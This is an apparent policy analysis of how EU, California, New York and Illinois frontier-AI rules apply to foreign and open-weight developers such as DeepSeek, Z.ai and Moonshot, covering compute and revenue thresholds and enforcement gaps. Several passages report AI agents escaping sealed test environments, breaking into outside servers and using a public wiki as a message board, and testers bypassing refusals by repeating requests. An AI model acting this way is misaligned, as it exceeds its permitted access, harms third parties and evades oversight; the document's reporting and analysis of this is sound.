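# Frontier AI developers outside the reach of misuse-safeguard rules

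## What the safeguard rules ask for and how a developer can fall outside them

The European Union, some US states and, to a lesser degree, the United Kingdom require developers of the most capable AI models to guard against misuse. Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause serious harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The rules do not cover some developers, especially Chinese laboratories and organisations that publish their models from abroad for anyone to download.

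Two models of similar ability illustrate the difference. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, evaluated V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in five subjects. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which the American company OpenAI had released some eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). OpenAI keeps GPT-5's inner workings private and sells access to it in California and the EU, whose laws were written to bind companies like OpenAI. DeepSeek published V4 Pro for download, and it had no establishment in the EU when the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported its chatbot app to Apple and Google as illegal content. EU law may well apply to DeepSeek, but that doesn't mean regulators can get the company to comply.

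### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. This ordinary meaning is loose and shifts as models improve, but a statute needs a fixed threshold. Legislators have mostly based it on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York uses the same figure. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties.

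Training a typical language model takes about six operations for each active parameter and each fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments of training text needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the EU's threshold and about an eleventh of California's. A developer can calculate this before training starts, which is a large part of the measure's appeal.

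Training compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that capability can also come after training, when a model reasons for longer, makes many attempts or uses software tools. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that samples repeatedly. The second model would fall below both thresholds. California's count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer, but not the compute used to run the finished model.

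A misuse safeguard is any measure that makes it harder to use a model for serious harm. A developer can train the model to decline dangerous requests, run a second program that screens questions and answers, watch accounts for signs of abuse, check who its users are, or release a new model to a few trusted customers first.

Most of these measures depend on the developer standing between the user and the model, as it does when the model runs on servers it controls and users send requests through a website or programming interface. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, anyone who has them can run, copy and alter the model without going through the developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) lists monitoring, screening,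 banning users and withdrawing the model as controls that a developer permanently gives up on release. The published model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but people with access to the weights can often remove them easily. The developer also can no longer see who is using the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

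### The duties

California places its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework covers how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments by the day it releases a new frontier model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and it has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes a death.

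The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) closely follows the Californian text but cuts the reporting time to 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models are much the same, covering evaluation, mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity.

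Nearly all of these requirements concern disclosure and process. Neither state's law sets a minimum refusal rate, requires a screening program or obliges companies to identify their users. A company describes its own precautions and must then follow them. It breaks the law if it makes a false statement about its compliance, but apparently not if it adopts a modest framework and follows it. A developer covered by these laws may therefore have weaker safeguards than one that is not covered. The laws add a public commitment that officials can hold the company to.

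The states also define the relevant harm narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. Read literally, the cyberattack clause does not cover attacks in which a person steers the model step by step, an ordinary form of misuse.

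### Scope, threshold and enforcement gaps

A scope gap exists where a law does not apply to what the developer does. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A laboratory that trains its model in Asia and offers no service in New York could argue that it does none of these. The statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. A public download fits this definition well, but the definition does not specify where a download takes place.

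A threshold gap exists where the developer or its model falls below a size test. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. The same assessment puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of California's $500 million threshold, although investors valued the company at $65 billion. At that revenue, California does not require a safety framework from Z.ai in 2026, however capable its models are. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, it will pass the threshold in 2028 and Z.ai will count as a large developer from 2029. A smaller developer must still provide a basic transparency report and incident reports if the law applies to it and its model exceeds 10^26 operations. California's legislature acknowledged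 in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

An enforcement gap exists where the law applies but the authorities cannot make the developer obey. The clearest example comes from data protection. Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) records that DeepSeek told the Italian regulator it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The regulator disagreed and ordered limits on DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data. DeepSeek was in effect claiming a scope gap, while the regulator faced an enforcement gap. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which gap exists until a court decides.

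More than one gap can apply to the same developer. If California lowered its revenue threshold, a company such as Z.ai might be legally required to have a safety framework, but the state would still need a way to collect a penalty from a company in Beijing.

A developer outside the rules may still take precautions. DeepSeek published a risk policy in December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will test models without their server-side protections before publishing weights, and its ethics committee must approve the riskier releases. The policy relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full safety analyses. Legal coverage does not make a model safe either. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a model's origin reveals little about how governments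 should govern it, and cites an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into another company's servers.

### The weakest-link argument

Someone planning harm can choose among models, and safeguards on one model do nothing to another. That person needs only one model that is capable enough and poorly guarded. Suppose a task requires capability c*, model i has capability c_i, and getting help from model i costs the user k_i in money, effort and risk of detection. The obstacle in the user's way is then

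min { k_i : c_i ≥ c* }

the cost of the cheapest adequate model. Stronger safeguards on any other model leave that minimum where it was. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe the institutional version of the problem: one company may judge a model too dangerous to release openly, and another can publish its equivalent with minimal evaluation.

DeepSeek's policy lets it publish a model under standard procedures if the model is weaker than the best existing open-weight model in a given area of risk, presumably because it would give attackers little that they could not already download. This threshold rises whenever any developer releases a stronger open-weight model, so a more capable model can then qualify.

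The argument is limited by the condition c_i ≥ c*. For the hardest tasks, an unguarded model may not be capable enough to replace a guarded one. AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind frontier closed models in cyber capability. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, but it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

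That lag gives defenders time to prepare, but it is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reads the result as a narrowing gap between a frontier that companies can control and one that nobody can. Averages also understate the danger from an attacker who can try again. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate were one in ten and the attempts were independent, ten more tries would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one should be harder to attack.

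Cost is a less reliable barrier. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, but a user can rent the hardware. If a smaller model is good enough, an open one may be cheaper. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long run on its simulated network costs about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far into the attack.

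The difficulty of running a large model privately probably does more to protect the public from casual offenders. Someone without the technical skill to do it may give up when a familiar chatbot refuses. That refusal protects less when the alternative takes little work. When V4 Pro occasionally declined one of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times.

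## How the EU AI Act reaches developers based abroad

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether they are established or located within the Union". A laboratory in Beijing that does so has the same duties as one in Paris. A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products.

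The European Commission, the EU's executive body, is solely responsible for enforcing these rules, which it does through its AI Office. It explained how it interprets them in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the rules authoritatively.

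### Placing a model on the market

Article 3 of the Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The article defines placing on the market as making the model available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it, as part of a commercial activity, for others to use or pass on in the EU, even if nobody pays.

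The Commission applies these definitions to open-weight models, so a developer that uploads one to a public repository for people in the EU to download has placed it on the market. The developer is the provider, not the company that runs the repository. A developer can also place a model on the market through a programming interface, a cloud service, a chatbot website or a mobile app. Even a model that a company keeps for internal use can count as placed on the market if the company needs it to provide a service to others or if its use affects people's rights in the EU.

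DeepSeek probably counts as a provider under the Act on two grounds. It published V4 Pro under its own name for anyone to download, and it offered Europeans a chatbot app. On the Commission's reading, either would be enough, even though DeepSeek has no EU office.

A developer that gives its weights away may still be engaged in commercial activity, because the definition covers free supply if it is part of a business. A company that sells access to a model while giving away the weights would struggle to show that the release is separate from its business. A university would have a better case. When the Commission chose a compute figure for identifying general-purpose models (10^23 FLOP, which any frontier model far exceeds), it disregarded models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research. It considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

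The Commission would treat the original developer as the provider even if the developer never offered the model to Europeans and another company brought it into the EU as part of a product. This would not apply if the developer had clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before that date comply, but GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in 2026, so the extension does not cover them.

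### Systemic risk

The duties that deal with misuse apply only to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities.

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the training-compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate their total compute before the main training run begins, so a notification can be due long before anyone outside the company can use the model. At this stage the system depends on developers reporting themselves. If a developer doesn't report, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the company for not notifying. The safety duties then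 apply from when the model crossed the threshold.

Under the Commission's method of counting compute, a capable model can have a low total. A developer must count the operations it used to generate private synthetic training data, but need not count those used to train the "parent" model in distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one. The Commission can still designate such models using criteria in an annex to the Act, which do not require 10^25 FLOP. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

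A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can also argue that the model is not among the most advanced. This could matter to Chinese laboratories, because the legal standard rises as the most advanced models improve. A company whose model matches the best American models of eight months earlier could submit benchmark scores to show the gap. The Commission would weigh those scores against how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The developer has to prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

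The Commission will not drop the classification because a developer has good safeguards, which it regards as a way to fulfil the duties. A developer that gets the classification dropped is released from those duties because other models are better, even though its own model may be no less dangerous than when it led the field.

### The duties and the open-source exemption

Article 53 gives every provider duties concerning documentation, information for other companies, copyright and training data. Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. Article 55 adds safety duties for providers of systemic-risk models. A free and open-source licence removes some of these obligations, but only for models without systemic risk.

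| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open-source | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based abroad | Yes | No | Yes |
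| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents and offensive cyber operations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They also include loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Unlike the laws of California and New York, Article 55 requires providers to reduce these risks, and the Commission can judge whether their measures are adequate. But the Act does not prescribe particular safeguards, such as a refusal rate or identity checks.

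To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and must license the model so that anyone can use, change and redistribute it without payment. A model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. The developer may still restrict dangerous uses in the licence, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate.

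The exemption rests on the idea that an open release already provides much of the transparency the Act seeks. That reasoning has little bearing on misuse, and publishing its weights does not exempt a frontier developer from the safety duties. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi must meet the full set of duties if they pass the systemic-risk threshold and enter the EU market, whatever their licence.

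A foreign developer whose model is below the threshold and who qualifies for the exemption does not have to appoint a representative, so the Commission may have nobody in the EU to contact. If the Commission later suspects that the model does pose systemic risk, it has to begin by approaching a company abroad that believed it did not need a representative.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is written in general terms, so providers have to work out what counts as adequate evaluation or mitigation. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out detailed measures. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only providers of systemic-risk models.

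A company that signs the Code can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission then focuses on checking that the company follows the Code, and may take its commitments into account when setting a fine. The Act grants a legal presumption of compliance only to companies that follow harmonised European standards, so signing the Code does not create one.

Companies that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties. The Commission expects them to report their measures to the AI Office and explain why those measures are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code. They may also face more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office knows less about what they do.

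The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories as of September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in other ways. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. TechInformed reported that the company had called it too restrictive.

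No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories. TechInformed noted the same about the first signatories in August 2025. A company can comply with the Act without signing, so their absence does not show that they are breaking the law. But a signature is one of the few public signs that a developer accepts the Act's authority, and the European Commission wrote in a published Q&A that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models had signed.

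Chinese model developers also did not sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which Meta did sign. Huxiu's commentary suggests that if they sign and promote their open weights in Europe, China may restrict the export of those weights, but if they hold back, they face case-by-case scrutiny in the EU and lose influence over its rules. This is the commentator's interpretation, and the companies may have simpler reasons, such as too little European revenue to justify the effort.

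### The Commission's powers and their first use

For the first year, the Commission could not penalise providers that ignored their duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four powers:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model or have others do so, which can include access to source code, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes.
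- Article 93 lets it order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A withdrawal stops further supply of a model, while a recall aims to take copies already supplied out of use. Before ordering either, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission can then make those commitments binding. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, without having to show that the model is unsafe.

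Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The question about monitoring bears most directly on misuse and is the hardest for an open-weight developer to answer.

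The safety questions may have gone to far fewer developers than the more than 30 often reported. Euractiv gives that figure for a separate set of questions about copyright, and Virkkunen confirmed only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received the safety questions.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so it is not publicly known whether any Chinese developer received or answered a request. Some of the known details would fit a Chinese laboratory, but they could also fit a number of Western companies. The requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, according to an Agence Europe report that Cornelißen cites. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal inquiries. However, MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory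 scrutiny across range of risks* describes an internal document showing that AI Office officials were monitoring DeepSeek closely, partly over misuse by malicious actors.

Euractiv reports that if a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a penalty only if it ignores that one too. A developer that never intends to pay a fine can ignore both requests.

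The enforcement that has become public concerns American companies. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to a summary of the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent the companies requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more information in November, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed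 in response.

The Act clearly applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report that described the legal status of the Hugging Face break-in as unclear for this reason. The Commission's guidelines may resolve this, because they count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run and require providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks throughout it.

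The companies' cooperation has made much of this oversight possible. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI filed a report on a separate incident, in which its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The EU's cybersecurity agency obtained access to test Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission prefers to work this way and expects to use its formal powers mainly when voluntary discussions prove insufficient. But in March an AI Office official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

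The AI Office has few staff for this work. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the office had 145 people, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure, 36, for the unit that evaluates models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early use of the enforcement powers, told Soares that the office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models.

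Because it has so few staff, the AI Office has to take much of what developers tell it on trust. In November, civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders that the heaviest duties depend on providers' own declarations. Uuk reports that they asked for the capacity to check claims about compute and test results, and for the Commission to go beyond requesting information and use evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

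Open-weight models are easier to test because the AI Office can download them without asking the developer. It would still need the developer's cooperation to see training records, internal risk assessments or the next model before its release.

### Fines and recalls against a company abroad

On the Commission's reading, the Act therefore covers a Chinese laboratory that publishes weights for Europeans to download or offers them a chatbot. The safety duties do not apply if its model falls below the 10^25 FLOP threshold and the Commission has not designated it. The Act does not apply at all if the laboratory never supplies the model to the EU or effectively excludes the EU market. For the strongest models that Europeans can freely download, the Act's main weakness is enforcement.

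How much that weakness matters depends on what the company has in Europe. A company that considers only its finances will comply if

C < qF + M

where C is the cost of complying, F is the expected fine, q is the probability that the Commission can collect it, and M is the value of the European business that the company would lose by defying the Commission. The fine cannot exceed 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so for any smaller company the maximum is €15 million.

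With 2025 revenue of $105 million, Z.ai would fall under the lower limit. A €15 million fine would equal at least a seventh of that revenue if a euro is worth a dollar or more. That would hurt a company that relies on its sales, but would matter much less to one that, like Z.ai, can draw on investors' money.

The Commission may have almost no chance of collecting the fine anyway. It can pursue a subsidiary, a bank account or money that European customers owe the company. If a company has none of these, the Commission would need help from authorities in its home country, and the AI Act cannot oblige a Chinese court to provide it. DeepSeek told the Italian data protection regulator that European law did not apply to it, and could give the Commission the same answer.

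The lost business, M, may therefore matter more than the fine. Chinese developers differ widely in how much European business they could lose. According to Huxiu's commentary, the German industrial company Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud and built Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software. A supplier with customers like that has good reason to maintain good relations with the Commission, while a laboratory that mostly publishes weights and earns its money in China has little to lose in Europe.

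An order to restrict or withdraw a model can work well against a service that the developer runs itself, because the developer can switch off access for European users. If it refuses, European authorities have to act through others, such as app stores or hosting companies.

Recalling published weights is much harder. A developer can delete the files from its own repository, but anyone who has a copy can upload it elsewhere. In September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models. If thousands of people have already downloaded a model, a recall could amount to little more than a public warning.

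Such a warning would still have some effect. Banks, manufacturers and public bodies would hesitate to build products on a model the Commission had recalled, and the risk of losing those users might persuade a developer to take more care with its next release. Someone planning an attack would be largely unaffected, because a copy already on their hardware would keep working.

The Act can best prevent misuse of an open-weight model before its weights are published, when the developer can still test the model, strengthen its refusals or decide not to release it. Developers are supposed to notify the Commission and assess risks at that stage. If a developer abroad does neither, the Commission may be unable to intervene until the weights are public.

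## Compute, revenue and territorial triggers in US state laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the binding rules for frontier developers come from individual states. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A similar Illinois law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds as the other two, phases in during 2027 and 2028.

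Older descriptions of New York's law can mislead because the legislature has rewritten it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original provisions with a text modelled on California's. Hochul had complained that the first version imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a law firm alert, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Some later summaries still give the old rules. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that New York has a $100 million compute-cost test and a 100-person threshold for catastrophic harm. The current text has no cost test, and its threshold is 50 people, as in California.

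### Training compute

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". The law therefore covers a company once it begins a training run it plans to take past 10^26 operations, possibly months before the model is finished. New York uses the same wording.

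Most people who modify someone else's model fall outside this definition. For example, a company might download an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, then use another 10^23 to retrain it to remove its refusals. The result is still a frontier model, but the retraining used only a thousandth of the threshold, so the company appears not to be a frontier developer. The original developer has to report on the version it released, but nobody has to report on the altered one.

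The count includes the developer's own later fine-tuning, but the statute does not mention distillation. A developer can apparently train on a stronger model's output without counting the operations used to train the stronger model. New York's original act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million, but the 2026 amendment dropped that provision.

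Outsiders have trouble checking a model's total training compute, since neither state requires developers to publish it. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, a model with 200 billion active parameters passes 10^26 operations after about 83 trillion training tokens. Anyone can read the number of parameters from published weights, but not the number of training tokens. If a foreign laboratory does not disclose that number, a state might have to go to court to establish that the law applies.

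### Revenue

The $500 million test for a large frontier developer combines the developer's gross revenue for the previous calendar year with that of its affiliates. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A laboratory that sells nothing can therefore count as large if it belongs to a big retail or social media group. A minority investor's revenue counts only if the investor has control.

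The test covers all revenue, including foreign sales and sales unrelated to AI. Investment does not count as revenue, so a start-up that has raised $10 billion but sold very little stays in the lower tier.

Basing a developer's status on the previous year's revenue makes that status predictable but delays the heavier duties for fast-growing companies. A company whose revenue rises from $200 million in 2026 to $1 billion in 2027 has only the lighter duties throughout 2027, whatever it releases that year, and becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028.

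### The link with the state

SB 53 has no clause limiting it to developers in California or to models available there, but this doesn't give it worldwide reach, because California's courts presume that the legislature did not intend to regulate conduct outside the state unless it made that intention clear. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the state's Supreme Court relied on this presumption when it refused to apply California's unfair competition law to overtime claims for work done in other states. The Attorney General would probably need to base a case on something the developer did in California, such as offering a chatbot, selling access to a model or supplying weights there.

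The territorial clause in New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state "in whole or in part", according to the version published by the New York State Senate. The clause concerns where the model is, and "operating" is a broad word. If a Manhattan bank downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the model is operating in New York, even if the developer has never dealt with anyone there. Read literally, the act would then require the developer to publish a transparency report.

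The registration rule is narrower. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not itself develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. A developer whose model reached New York only through other people's actions could argue that it does not have to register, but this would fail if a court held that publishing weights for anyone to download counts as deploying them in New York.

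The act's definition of "person" also seems to leave out government bodies, so the act may not cover a model developed by a foreign government's own research institute. A state-owned company would still count as a person because it is a company.

### Duties and penalties in each tier

California and New York divide the duties in nearly the same way.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
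|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new model (release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions, contact details) | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Allow safety staff to report dangers without retaliation (California) | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous channel |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
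| Add summaries of risk assessments to the report on each new model | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Register and pay a share of the regulator's costs (New York) | No | Yes |
| Pay civil penalties for breaking the transparency and reporting rules | No | Yes |

A developer with revenue of $400 million breaks the law if it releases a model without the basic report or fails to report an incident, but neither state's act sets a fine for either violation. An employee in California who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Otherwise, the lower tier depends largely on developers' willingness to comply.

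For large developers, California's penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. New York's is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Suppose a large developer releases two models in a year without publishing a framework or the two model reports, and without sending the four quarterly summaries. If each missing document counts as a violation, the maximum penalty is $7 million in California and $19 million in New York, or about 1.4% and 3.8% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue just above $500 million. New York can add $1,000 for every day that the company fails to register, or $365,000 a year.

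According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, before the act's start date. The state's Department of Financial Services has opened registration for large developers, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. The department must publish a list of the companies that register, which will show whether any foreign developers have accepted the state's authority.

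Both acts contain a rule that bears on the weakest-link argument. When a developer assesses catastrophic risk, it may disregard information that is publicly available in similar form only if the source is not an AI model of this general kind. A company in California therefore cannot discount a danger on the ground that a Chinese open-weight model already gives the same answer. DeepSeek's risk policy does allow this.

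Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act adds a requirement for outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind. As Levi and colleagues explain, large developers must register from 1 January 2027 and have a safety framework from 1 January 2028. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the act, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The penalties match New York's. An audit could reveal that a company is not following its own framework, but not whether the framework is demanding enough. Regulators in the other two states might learn that a company is not following its framework only from an incident or a whistleblower.

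### Why legislators chose these tests

The compute figure and the first dollar figure come from SB 1047, a stricter bill that passed the California legislature in 2024. According to the California State Assembly, the committee-stage version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have set the compute figure.

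A cost test exempts smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. If the rent falls to $1.40, the same run costs $97 million, and the law no longer covers the developer even though the model is identical. That outcome is a poor fit for a law concerned with what a model can do, though critics of regulation could welcome it.

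Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still kept the 10^26 compute threshold. But its duties are much lighter than SB 1047's, and the legislature stressed in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states.

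New York moved from a spending test to a revenue test. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the version that passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The amended act instead uses California's threshold of $500 million in revenue for the upper tier. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the change as part of a broader replacement of New York's text with California's.

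The change from a $100 million threshold to a $500 million one has a larger effect than it appears to, because the first measures spending and the second measures revenue. Almost any company that trains a model with 10^26 operations will have spent about $100 million, so the old test would have placed most frontier developers under the full set of duties. But a company can reach the compute threshold with investors' money while earning far less than $500 million, so the new test exempts well-funded companies with few customers, including any that give their best models away.

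There is a reasonable case for the revenue test, because writing a framework, commissioning assessments and answering regulators takes staff, and small companies that cannot afford this may be driven out. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a company's models are. A company's customers may be paying for something other than its most capable model, and an attacker who downloads free weights adds nothing to its sales.

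A test based only on training compute can miss a developer that reaches the frontier through better data, better algorithms or distillation. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in 2024, was competitive with leading American models of its time. DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final training run at under $6 million, and its published figures imply about 3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the states' threshold.

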